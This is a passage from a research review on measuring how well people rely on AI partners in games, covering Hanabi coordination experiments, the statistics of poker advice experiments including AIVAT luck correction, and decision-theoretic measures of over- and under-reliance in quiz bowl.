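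The human baseline is especially uncertain. Bard and colleagues noticed that people online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the data. Fukushima and colleagues downloaded 1,500 recent games, of which 420 were unfinished. Dizdarević and colleagues released 1,858 two-player games, which average 23.4 points, with none below 13. If the baseline were 23.4 instead of 17, Other-Play's uplift would be −7.6.

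Whether the two people know each other also matters. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AIs trained with human data outscored human experts when everybody played with strangers. With expert partners, the human experts did better than the AIs, though these groups were small. An organiser should therefore draw the human pairs from the same pool as the people in the mixed pairs, and give both kinds of pair the same time to practise together.

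The AI baseline leaves a mixed pair almost no room to show complementarity, because the best AI pairs average more than 24 points and some shuffles make the maximum of 25 impossible. Beating that baseline is also irrelevant if a person has to hold one of the two hands, in which case uplift and fit are more useful measures.

Studies may score lost games differently. Under the standard rule, a third failed play reduces the score to zero, but Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, let teams keep the points they had by then. A pair that reaches 20 points in half its games and fails with 12 in the other half averages 10 under the first rule and 16 under the second. Organisers should report how often games end in failure as well as the average score.

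With these precautions, a mixed pair's score can show which of two AIs is the better partner for a given group of people, especially if both AIs play the same shuffles. It cannot show who was responsible for a low score, but rotating partners helps with this. A player who scores poorly with everyone is probably weak, while one who scores poorly with only one AI has probably learned different conventions.

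### Scores and preferences

Siu and colleagues expected people to do better with Other-Play than with SmartBot, a rule-based AI that uses common human conventions. In their 2021 experiment, 29 people played three games with each AI, in balanced order, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about preference, trust, understanding and skill. Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same.

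One player scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, yet gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Another complained that Other-Play ignored hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away". The difference between the two AIs was not significant, but with so few people, this does not show that they were equally good partners. Of the five players whose totals differed most, four scored higher with Other-Play.

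A larger experiment tested which measures predict people's opinion of an AI. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play eight games each, four with one AI and four with another. The first game with each AI was for practice. There were eight AIs in all, including one that moved at random, and players earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score. After each set of four games, they answered questions about teamwork, trust and predictability, which the researchers combined into one rating. These are some of the correlations with that rating:

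| Measure | All eight AIs | Without the random AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the games with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| The AI's score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| The AI's score with other kinds of AI | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of the AI's moves | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| How far each move depended on the partner's last one (curved fit) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| How often the AI discarded a card it knew was playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

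Siu and colleagues conclude that several other measures predict people's opinion of an AI better than the score they achieve with it does. The correlation between score and rating was 0.20, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings, even though the players had a financial reason to care about their score.

The ranking of the other measures is much less certain. Each has only one value per AI, so the right-hand column compares just seven AIs, however many people rated them. Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding a known playable card one percentage point more often would lower the rating by 9 points out of 35. But none of the seven did this on more than about 0.5% of turns, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond the data.

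Players could also press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed a card the AI had played, 43% were for cards that were certain to fail given the information the AI had. These presses are better evidence that obvious mistakes annoy people than the correlations are. The AIs trained with off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, so the preference for SmartBot in 2021 did not mean that people dislike learned partners in general.

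Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, used Hanabi to test two new questionnaires. In their experiment, 94 students played two games each with another person, a rule-based AI called Piers and a learned AI called Rainbow. Rainbow had trained only with Piers, so the researchers expected it to be hard for people to understand. The average ratings, from 1 to 6, were:

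| Partner | How cooperative the partner was | Sense of being a team | The player's own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Piers | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Rainbow | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

The questionnaire answers clearly separate Rainbow from the other two partners. The gap between Piers and the human partner is small, and it may partly reflect players' opinions of AI, because the researchers revealed the partner's identity just before the questions. Players rated their own contribution about equally with all three partners, even when the teamwork was poor, so an organiser who wants to know why a pair failed should not rely on the person's account alone.

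Attig and colleagues have not yet tested whether the ratings relate to performance or to how often people follow an AI's suggestions. Until someone does, a high rating is evidence that people would be willing to keep playing with an AI, which matters if they can choose their partners, but not that they rely on it well.

### Stand-ins for people, and language models

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so Dizdarević and colleagues built AIs that imitate human players and can replace them when researchers test other AIs. In two-player games, these AIs averaged 22.8 points with each other. Paired with them, an AI trained with off-belief learning averaged 21.0, one trained with other-play averaged 13.9, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.4. DeepSeek-R1's average rose to 9.9 when its instructions described the human conventions, but it still scored zero in at least half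 of those games.

DeepSeek-R1 is now an old model, and Chirra and colleagues worked with current coding agents. They gave the agents a written description of basic human conventions and asked them to write programs that play Hanabi. When paired with a bot that follows the same conventions, these programs did better than earlier methods. When the researchers used the programs to guide self-play training, the resulting AIs got the best scores of any method tested, with that bot and with the human stand-ins. Describing the conventions in words may therefore be an easier way to prepare AIs to play with people than collecting thousands of human games.

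Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 somewhat older language models. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, while experienced people average roughly 18 to 23. Teams that mixed a stronger and a weaker model scored higher than teams of only the weaker model and lower than teams of only the stronger one. This suggests that the models, unlike AIs trained only by self-play, do not develop codes that other models cannot read. Both this study and *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) tested models only in simulation.

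None of these experiments with language models included human partners. The stand-ins of Dizdarević and colleagues predict a person's exact move 63% of the time in two-player games, but the researchers have not tested them in games with people yet. The stand-ins also learned from games between people, which contain few examples of a person losing patience with an AI. A good score with them shows that an AI can follow human conventions, but a person might still stop trusting it after a strange move.

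### What reliance means when there is no answer to accept

Hanabi players rely on a partner when they act on a hint. Researchers can roughly measure this reliance from the moves by calculating how likely each played card was to fail, given only what the hints literally said. A player who plays a card with a 5/8 chance of failure is probably relying on an idea of what the partner meant, while playing a card that is certain to succeed requires no trust in the partner's intentions.

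Fukushima and colleagues applied it to 2,035 older games between people and three rule-based AIs. Two of these, Intentional and Full, choose hints to prompt a particular human action, while the third, Outer, gives informative hints without aiming for a particular action. People took about the same literal risk with all three, playing cards with an average 38 to 41% chance of failure. But their plays actually failed between 14.4% and 34.4% of the time, most often with Outer.

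This looks like too much reliance on Outer, as if people read recommendations into hints that did not contain them. That may have been reasonable, because the software chose an AI at random for each game and half the participants played no more than two games, so most had little chance to learn how their partner gave hints. Two people made 53% of the plays. Some players may instead have misjudged the odds, which would look the same in the record.

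The definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance that work for quiz bowl do not carry over, because there is no separate AI answer to accept or refuse. A hint is only evidence about what the AI wants, and the player may misunderstand it. Suppose an AI gives a hint because it wants its partner to play a red 1:

| What the player thinks the AI wants | What the player does | What happened |
|---|---|---|
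| Play the red 1 | Plays the red 1 | Understood the hint and relied on it |
| Play the red 1 | Discards another card | Understood the hint but did not rely on it |
| Play the yellow 1 | Plays the yellow 1 | Relied on a misreading |
| Nothing in particular | Discards another card | Missed the message |

The second and fourth rows contain the same move, but only the second could be under-reliance. In the third row, the player trusted the AI and still made the wrong move. Advising the player to trust the AI less would not fix this, because the pair needs a shared convention.

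To tell these cases apart, an organiser would have to log:

- the full shuffle and every move, from which researchers can calculate the literal odds;
- any conventions the players agreed on beforehand;
- the action the AI wanted each hint to produce, which a program like Intentional already works out when it chooses the hint;
- the move the player planned before the hint;
- what the player thought the hint meant, and how sure they were.

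The last two require asking players questions during the game, which could make them think harder than usual. The organiser should ask these questions on a random sample of turns and check whether play changes on those turns.

To test whether following the hint was a good decision, researchers could compare the move the player had planned with the one the AI's hint was meant to prompt. They would play the game out many times from each move, using shuffles that fit what the player knew. Using only the real shuffle would penalise players for cards they could not see. The organiser should also log how the AI interprets the person's hints. Otherwise a person who gives clear hints to an AI that misreads them will look like a poor partner.

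## Poker: separating help from luck

Nobody appears to have held a poker event for teams of people and AI in 2025 or 2026, or published an experiment in which a program advised people during a hand. In tag team poker, a format familiar from the World Series of Poker, human partners take turns at one seat. Richards (2026), in *Cards & Clubs Invitational Will Mix Poker With Golf in South Florida*, reports that a corporate event will use the format in January 2027. The nearest experiment with AI advice used Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and secret orders. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) found that even novices did not follow the advice blindly.

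Poker is a useful hard case because an organiser who could measure the value of advice in poker could probably do it in most games with a lot of luck.

### Why the usual rules forbid mixed teams

Ordinary poker allows one player to a hand, so taking advice during a hand is cheating, whether from a friend or from a solver (a program that calculates near-optimal play). According to Card Player, the World Series of Poker announced in 2023 that anyone caught using a solver during a hand could be disqualified. Supporters of a later champion used laptops near the final table. Deal Me In's *WSOP Cracks Down* reports that the organisers responded by banning charts, apps and other electronic help throughout the tournament room, for spectators as well as players.

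Online rooms are also getting stricter about third-party software. PokerNews' *Online Poker Players on GGPoker Can No Longer Use a HUD* (2026) reports that GGPoker has banned all such software, including displays of opponents' statistics. Miller's *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives* (2026) reports that the site scheduled automatic warnings to begin on 1 December.

Players may still study with software away from the table. *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (Ganzfried and Chiswick, 2019) uses machine learning to extract a rule that people can easily apply from computed strategies. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Upping the Ante*, the professional player Jason Les says his colleagues had improved by adopting game theory tools. The "people alone" baseline in poker therefore includes earlier help from software, so an experiment would measure only what advice adds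 during play.

The organiser of a private game can set different rules if everybody agrees to them. The person and the AI should then share one seat and one hand of cards. If they had separate seats at the same table, they would be colluding, because each could tell the other which cards were out of play. Nobody could separate that advantage from the value of good advice.

Forbidding teammates to talk during play would not remove their advantage, because they could still plan together beforehand. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) distinguishes teams that can communicate during play, teams that can only plan beforehand, and teams that can do neither. Suppose two partners each secretly choose left or right, and win if they choose the same side and their opponent fails to guess which. If each partner tosses a coin, they match half the time and the opponent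 guesses wrong in half of those cases, so they win 25% of the time. If they toss one coin together beforehand and both follow it, they always match and win 50% of the time.

According to *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), joint plans can be arbitrarily better than independent ones. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (2020) gives the example of two poker players colluding against a third. In this theory, a person and an AI who share a seat and talk freely count as a single player, so their score includes no advantage from joint planning.

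### How many hands a result needs

Players measure results in big blinds (bb) per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Strong professionals win about 5 bb per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), so advice that added 5 would raise a break-even player to that level.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (*AIVAT*, 2016) had a program play a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against itself. The standard deviation of its winnings was 25.96 chips per hand, or about 13 big blinds. For the total over 100 hands, the standard deviation is 10 times as large (the square root of 100), or about 130 big blinds.

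Let s be the standard deviation per 100 hands and d the gain the organiser hopes to find. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level:

hands in each condition = 100 × 2 × 7.85 × s² / d²

With s = 130 and d = 5, this comes to about 1.06 million hands with advice and as many without. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes a 120,000-hand match in 2017 between their program Libratus and four professionals, who took 20 days to play it. At that pace, four people would need almost a year to play all 2.1 million hands.

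Measuring complementarity takes fewer hands involving people than measuring uplift does, if the AI is a program that can play quickly. The AI can play millions of hands alone against the same opponent, which gives an almost exact estimate of its average. The factor of 2 then drops out of the formula, and the team needs to play only 530,000 hands.

That is still far beyond any match to date. In 2015, the program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 bb per 100 over 80,000 hands. Professionals consider this a huge margin, yet Burch and colleagues describe it as only on the edge of statistical significance. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a 95% margin of error of 9 bb per 100 after 80,000 hands when s = 130.

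### Dealing the same cards twice

The organisers of the Libratus match reduced the luck of the deal by splitting the professionals into two pairs. One pair received the cards that Libratus held against the other pair, so a run of good cards helped both sides equally.

To measure uplift, an organiser could deal the same cards to two people playing against the same program, one with advice and one without. Suppose both hold a pair of kings against a pair of aces, and the person with advice loses 40 big blinds while the other loses 60. The difference is 20 big blinds in favour of advice, even though both players lost.

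If r is the correlation between the results at the two tables, this design multiplies the number of hands needed by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.4 would cut 1.06 million hands in each condition to about 640,000. The correlation falls when play at the tables diverges, for example because one player folds and the other stays in for a large pot. The organiser should estimate the correlation in a pilot. The organiser should also switch which player gets the advice halfway through the experiment, so that a difference in skill isn't mistaken for an effect of the AI.

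### Correcting for luck with AIVAT

AIVAT, the method of Burch and colleagues, goes further by adjusting each result for luck. It needs a "value function", which estimates how much a player can expect to win from any position. After every card, and every choice by a player whose strategy the researchers know, it compares the new estimate with the average over everything that could have happened and subtracts the difference from the result.

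Here is an invented hand in which the team plays a program:

| What happens | Team's expected result (bb) | Luck to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last card | +6 | |
| A good last card arrives | +22 | 16 |
| The team makes a slightly poor bet | +20 | |
| The program calls, as it does half the time, and loses | +28 | 8 |

The team won 28 bb, but its adjusted result is 28 − 16 − 8 = +4 bb. That is the 6 bb its position was worth, minus the 2 bb its poor bet cost. AIVAT corrects only for events whose probabilities the researchers know, so the team's own mistake stays in the result. AIVAT also averages over the other hands the program could have held while making the same bets.

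These are the hands needed to detect 5 bb per 100, using the standard deviations from Burch and colleagues:

| Method | Standard deviation per 100 hands | Uplift, both conditions together | Complementarity, team hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 130 bb | 2.1 million | 530,000 |
| Correcting for card luck only | 106 bb | 1.4 million | 360,000 |
| AIVAT | 40 bb | 210,000 | 51,000 |

AIVAT cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of about ten, and a better value function can cut it further. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a larger reduction with the stronger program DeepStack, and *PokerSkill* (2026) reports a factor of about 30 for matches against GTO Wizard AI, one of the strongest current programs. The four professionals of 2017 could play 51,000 hands in nine days.

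Provost and colleagues show that chip winnings can be misleading. They had language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI. GPT-5.4 won 29 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.6 won 21, but correcting for luck turned these wins into losses of 18 and 20.

Mixed teams pose a difficulty that these models did not, because nobody knows the probability that a person will follow or reject advice. The full saving is still possible if the opponent is a program with a known strategy, since in a two-player game good luck for one side is bad luck for the other. If two mixed teams play each other, only the correction for card luck remains. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) confirms that AIVAT loses power as the number of known strategies falls.

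They also warn that researchers must finalize the value function before seeing the results. By tuning one to existing data, they made all 14 players in a set of games appear to win about 200 bb per 100 hands, which is impossible because every chip one player wins is lost by another. A separate method that weights estimates by their uncertainty needed up to 43% fewer hands on the same data but may introduce some bias.

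### The Pluribus match of 2019

Those data came from Pluribus, a program for six-player poker. In 2019 it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. It lost chips overall, but after AIVAT reduced the effect of luck, its estimated win rate was 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5.

The researchers tested only whether Pluribus was profitable, using a one-sided test that gave a p-value of 0.028. An ordinary 95% interval for its win rate runs from −0.1 to 9.7 bb per 100, so the match is much weaker evidence about the size of its advantage. If the researchers had repeated the match with a person allowed to overrule Pluribus, the difference between the two win rates would have had a standard error of at least 3.5. The person's contribution would have had to be about 10 bb per 100 for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

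A second experiment is a better model for a mixed team. Two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, so the professional's strategy was the only unknown one at the table. The standard errors were 2.2 and 2.0 bb per 100. At that precision, an organiser could detect an uplift of 5 bb per 100 with about 14,000 hands with advice and 14,000 without, which would take roughly six people playing as many hands as each professional did. Six people would still be too few to say much about people in general, for the same reasons that apply to the nine quiz bowl teams.

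### When a correct call loses

Measuring reliance is harder than measuring the win rate because a good decision often loses. Suppose the pot holds 15 bb, including the opponent's last bet, and the team must pay 5 to call. From what the team can see, it will win 40% of the time. Folding is worth nothing from this point on, while calling is worth:

0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 5 = +3 bb

A player who plans to fold but calls on the AI's advice has made a good decision, even though the call loses in 60 out of 100 such hands. An organiser who labelled decisions by their outcomes would record over-reliance in those 60 hands, and would label a player who rejected the advice and folded as correct in the same 60.

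The organiser can instead record the action the player planned before seeing the advice, as in the quiz bowl bonuses, and have a solver calculate what each action was worth:

gain from advice = expected value of final action − expected value of planned action

For this hand, the possible results are:

| Planned | AI's advice | Final action | Gain from advice | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | Call | Call | +3 | Appropriate reliance |
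| Fold | Call | Fold | 0 | Under-reliance, costing 3 |
| Call | Fold | Fold | −3 | Over-reliance |
| Call | Fold | Call | 0 | Correctly rejected bad advice |

As in Hanabi, the solver must average over the cards that the player could not see.

*WSOP Names GTO Wizard Official Poker Training Partner for 2026 Series* (Thomas, 2026) describes a simpler version already shown on television, a graphic that shows whether a player chose the solver's preferred action. An experiment also needs to measure the size of each error, because some departures from the solver's choice barely reduce a player's expected winnings.

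Sometimes two actions are equally good. Solvers look for an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy, and an equilibrium strategy often chooses randomly between two actions. If the solver calls half the time and folds half the time, both actions have the same value against an equilibrium opponent. The organiser should leave such hands out of the rates for over-reliance and under-reliance. A player who always folds in these hands still becomes predictable. Provost and colleagues call this a frequency mistake, and it takes many hands to detect.

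### When the solver is a poor judge

As with the chess playouts, the program that judges the decisions should be stronger than the one that gives the advice, or at least have much more time, because otherwise copying the AI would always count as perfect play.

Scoring decisions with a strong solver may still undervalue what a person contributes, because equilibrium play is not always the best way to beat a weak opponent. Suppose the pot holds 10 bb and the AI recommends a bluff of 10 bb with a hand that cannot win if the opponent calls. An equilibrium opponent would fold half the time, so the bluff is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 bb, the same as giving up. Against an opponent who folds only 20% of the time, it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 bb. A person who has noticed this and refuses to bluff saves the team 6 bb on average, but a solver that assumes an equilibrium opponent would score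 the refusal no higher than the bluff.

Some programs can also exploit opponents' habits. *Playing the Player* (2025) describes Patrick, a program built to exploit human weaknesses, which made a profit across 64,000 hands at stakes of one and two cents. To test whether people add anything by reading their opponents, organisers should therefore include a program that adapts in the AI-alone baseline.

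Overruling the AI can also make its later advice worse. Pluribus works out how it would have played every hand it could hold, so that its bets do not reveal its cards. If a person sharing its seat refuses to bluff, opponents may learn to fold whenever the team bets, while the program keeps advising as if they expected bluffs. An adviser for a mixed team would need to model how its partner plays.

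An organiser could use programs with deliberate flaws as the weak opponents, such as one that calls too often. Because the organiser knows each program's strategy, a computer can estimate the value of each action against that program, and AIVAT still works. Some sessions should use an opponent without the flaw, because a team that stops bluffing against both opponents has not noticed the flaw.

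## Do these games measure appropriate reliance?

In poker, a solver can estimate what a decision was worth before anyone knows how the hand will end. Quiz bowl has no solver, so its log contains only who turned out to be right, and chess and Hanabi records usually contain even less about why a person relied on the AI. A score built from such records measures appropriate reliance only if it passes four tests:

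- It depends on the quality of the choice to rely, and not just on the result.
- The same person gets a similar score on different occasions.
- It shows whether people rely less on an AI that gets worse and more on one that improves.
- It predicts how people rely on AI outside the game.

No game has passed all of them so far:

| Game | Quality of the choice | Same person, similar score | Response to a better or worse AI | Prediction outside the game |
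|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz bowl | Labels depend on who was right | No retest | Some, but without random assignment | No evidence |
| Chess | Records rarely include the person's own move | Centaur ratings last, but so might better equipment | Simulations only | No evidence |
| Hanabi | Misread hints look like misplaced reliance | No retest | Little sign of it | No evidence |
| Poker | A solver could judge it | No experiment | No experiment | No experiment |

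### Stability, and response to the AI

Nobody has published scores for the same quiz bowl team on two separate occasions. The 2025 scores are also so noisy that they would look unstable even if the teams never changed. By the best estimate, each team had about 57 chances to under-rely and missed about four of them, or 7%. Let V be the variance of the teams' true rates, r the average rate and n the number of chances per team. The correlation between two tests of the same teams would be about

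V / [V + r(1 − r)/n]

If the true rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, this comes to 0.58. Raising it to 0.8 would take about 160 chances per team.

Practice complicates a retest because a team's second score should be better than its first. Gor and colleagues report that inaccuracies on bonuses fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. A retest should therefore check whether the teams stay in roughly the same order.

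The best evidence of stability comes from outside the four games. Riedl and Weidmann estimated people's ability to work with a chatbot twice, once from questions the AI could usually solve and once from the rest. The two estimates correlated at 0.80 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.96), but both came from the same session and measured accuracy with AI, not errors of reliance. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people's ability to work alone was stable between an earlier and a later set of questions, but they did not retest anyone with an AI on another day.

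Quiz bowl players clearly responded to something about their AIs. Muting rates ranged from 30% to 100% across round themes. On bonuses, teams changed their answer 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, but 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed. However, a new theme changed the questions as well as the AIs' accuracy, and the teams had chosen their own AIs. To measure how much people adjust to an AI's accuracy, a researcher has to vary that accuracy at random and keep everything else the same.

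In the Hanabi games described earlier, people took similar risks with AIs whose hints differed in reliability, but most played too few games to learn the difference.

### Good choices that turn out badly

The main objection to the quiz bowl measures, which also came up with poker, is that they don't distinguish good decisions from lucky ones. When the AI turns out to be wrong, the log records a team that sensibly followed it as over-relying, while a team that stubbornly kept its own answer appears to have used good judgment.

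Gor and colleagues give 0% as the ideal rate for both over-reliance and under-reliance, but add that bad questions and outdated information make it unrealistic. Even with perfect questions, people who always chose the answer more likely to be right would not reach 0%, because they cannot know in advance which answer is right.

Luck tends to even out over many questions, so labels based on outcomes can still help rank teams that face the same questions and AI answers. They are much less useful for comparing tournaments, because the lowest error rate an ideal judge could achieve depends on the questions. An error rate of 4% might be excellent in one event and poor in another.

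Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out another problem with the usual definition, which can make the same team appear to rely on the AI both too little and too much. A team that does better than the people alone but worse than the AI alone seems to have relied on the AI too little, since it could have done better by copying every AI answer. But when researchers count the errors in such experiments, they often find that most came from accepting wrong AI answers, which the usual definition calls over-reliance.

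Their solution is to separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person takes the AI's answer. It leaves out cases in which the person and the AI agree, because nobody can tell there whose answer the person used. They then compare four scores:

- **Baseline (R₀):** the better of always keeping the human answer and always taking the AI's.
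- **Ideal judge (R):** the average score of somebody who sees the question and both answers, knows how likely each is to be right, and always picks the better bet.
- **Ideal judge with a quota (Rᵐ):** the same, except that this judge must take the AI's answer exactly as often as the real person did.
- **Real person (B):** the score that the person actually achieved.

This gives two kinds of loss, each as a share of what an ideal judge could gain over the baseline:

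reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, while discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues credit the underlying idea to Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who distinguished "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on what a person could expect at the time, from "outcome-graded" reliance.

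### Two teams with the same error rate

Suppose two teams each disagree with their AI on the same ten questions, six about science and four about music. On every question, either the team or the AI is right. The AI has an 80% chance of being right on each science question and a 20% chance on each music question. An attentive team could have learned this in earlier rounds.

Always taking the AI's answer would get 5.6 questions right on average (6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2), and never taking it would get 4.4, so the baseline is 5.6. An ideal judge would follow the AI on science only and get 8 right. The real teams do this:

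| | Ideal judge | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers taken on science, out of 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| AI answers taken on music, out of 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Reliance level | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Average number right (B) | 8.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Ideal judge with the same reliance level (Rᵐ) | 8.0 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Reliance loss | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Discrimination loss | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Each team gets an average of 3.2 questions wrong, and even an ideal judge would get 2 of those wrong. The other 1.2 errors have a different cause in each team. Team A knows where its AI is strong but follows it too often. Team B follows its AI exactly as often as it should, but on the wrong questions, taking its advice on a music question and rejecting it on a science question.

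Team A might improve if it knew that the AI is right in only 56% of their disagreements. This would not help Team B, which needs to learn that the AI is good at science and bad at music.

Over-reliance and under-reliance rates partly reflect this difference, but they also penalise the ideal judge. On average, the ideal judge gives up 1.2 of the 4.4 right answers it starts with, an over-reliance rate of about 27%. The rates for Teams A and B are about 64% and 41%. A reader who expected a perfect team to score 0% would greatly underrate all three.

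### What the method found, and where it falls short

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three earlier experiments, including the law school test from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where the original researchers suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than an ideal judge would have, but this accounted for little of their loss, nearly all of which came from following it on the wrong questions. An organiser with a similar result should therefore try to show players where the AI is weak, since a general warning to trust it less would do little good.

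In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal judge would barely have improved on it. People who learned the AI's accuracy did better than people who saw coloured highlights on the text. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but the first group had a smaller discrimination loss.

The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some answered before seeing the AI's prediction, as the Maryland teams did, and others saw it along with the question. Answering first reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss. If quiz players behave the same way, the Maryland results overstate how well people would decide how often to follow an AI that shows its answer straight away.

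The ideal judge's score is hard to estimate because a real quiz question appears once and has one right answer, whereas the ten-question example gives the chances. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the frequencies in their data as the true chances. When questions never repeat, this gives the ideal judge perfect hindsight, so luck affects the comparison again. In the example, that judge would get all ten right, and somebody who made the best choice on every question would still appear to have lost two. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with similar questions grouped together, which avoids this problem. An organiser using the method should report both versions.

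The method also assumes that people choose between two existing answers, so no team can beat a judge who always picks the better one. The Maryland teams beat that standard because they sometimes came up with a new answer. Their total loss would therefore be negative, even though they made dozens of reliance errors. Anyone applying the method to quiz bowl should analyse the new answers separately and, when there are two AIs, decide how to treat a choice between three answers.

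Finally, a large discrimination loss does not show what the person misjudged. Team B's players may have misjudged the AI's knowledge of music or their own, and telling which would require their estimates of both.

### Complementarity as evidence about a process

Both teams in the example achieved complementarity, averaging 6.8 right answers against a baseline of 5.6, but each missed half of the gain that good judgement would have brought. A team can therefore achieve complementarity even when its reliance is quite poor.

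*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* offers an answer from philosophy, starting from four weaknesses of complementarity. Researchers have little theory of how people and AI systems combine their answers. They can establish complementarity only once they know the right answers, so it can't guide a decision as someone makes it. It is also relative, so a person who is right 20% of the time and an AI that is right 25% of the time achieve it by being right 30% of the time together. Finally, a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how large the gain was or what resources it took.

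The paper proposes treating complementarity as evidence of reliability rather than as the goal. It draws on reliabilism, the view that people are justified in accepting a belief if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. A patient can't check a diagnosis that a doctor made with an AI's help, but can ask whether doctors using that AI in that way have a good record. That record includes past complementarity, as well as whether the results hold after updates to the AI, whether the test cases resemble the patient's case, and whether the doctors have suitable training and supervision.

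This is a sensible use of a tournament result, but it shows how narrow the Maryland record is. A record supports a process only if the task, the AI and the way people use it stay the same, though the people may change. The Maryland teams changed AIs between rounds, and the organisers rewrote the bonus rules for 2026. The 2025 results are therefore evidence about experienced players with two agents of that kind under the 2025 rules, and provide little evidence about any particular AI.

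An average can also hide failures on one type of case. A team might gain 10 points on science and lose 4 on music, and still show complementarity overall. A patient with an unusual condition would want to see the team's results for similar cases.

The proposal addresses a different question from Guo and colleagues. People who receive a team's answers mainly need to know how often those answers are right, but whoever trains the team also needs to know why some are wrong, which a record of complementarity does not show.

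### Players who want to win

Another objection is that players try to win games, not to answer as many questions correctly as possible. QANTA ranks the human teams by games won, so a team that is far behind may follow an AI it does not believe.

How much this matters depends on the rules. A 2025 bonus had no penalty for wrong answers, so whatever the score, a team improved its chance of winning by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Winning and accuracy can favor different choices on tossups, because of the penalty, and on 2026 bonuses, because of the charge for looking. A researcher can account for this by judging each choice by the payoff the players faced, as the method of Guo and colleagues allows, and by leaving out the last few questions of each game.

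### Experts and volunteers

The 2025 players were experienced at quiz bowl and had volunteered for an event about AI. They may have been more curious about AI than most people and better at spotting its mistakes. The difference between enthusiasts and crowd workers in the earlier computer-teammate experiment suggests that expertise matters a lot.

The players are useful to study because many of the people who will use AI at work are also experts, and laboratory studies rarely include them. But that doesn't make the players representative of doctors or lawyers, and nine teams are too few to show how widely people vary. Riedl and Weidmann found in their analysis of *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that on some tasks people differed nearly as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement. Organisers could address this by giving a tournament's questions and AI answers to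 a second, less experienced group, such as students who have never played.

### When the AI is nearly always right

As AI systems improve, blind copying becomes hard to tell from good judgement. Suppose that a team is right on 43% of questions by itself, as in 2025, and that it is no more likely to be right when its AI is. The only questions that can expose blind copying are those the team gets right and the AI gets wrong:

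| AI's accuracy | Score from always copying | Score of a perfect chooser | Revealing cases in 160 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 59% | 77% | 28 |
| 89% | 89% | 94% | 8 |
| 98% | 98% | 99% | 1 |

The best systems on the 2026 leaderboard are already in the second row, and chess engines are beyond the third. At that level, a team that accepts the AI's answers without thinking about them will have an excellent score and almost no under-reliance.

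Copying an AI that is usually right is sensible on average, but a player who does so may not have judged the answers at all. That matters if the AI later gets worse or meets a kind of question it can't answer. To detect copying without judgement, an organiser must include enough wrong AI answers. These should be real mistakes by weaker models, because made-up errors may be easier or harder to spot. The players should also know that the AI's accuracy may vary. Otherwise the organiser would be misleading people who had sensibly decided to trust it.

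### From trivia to medicine and law

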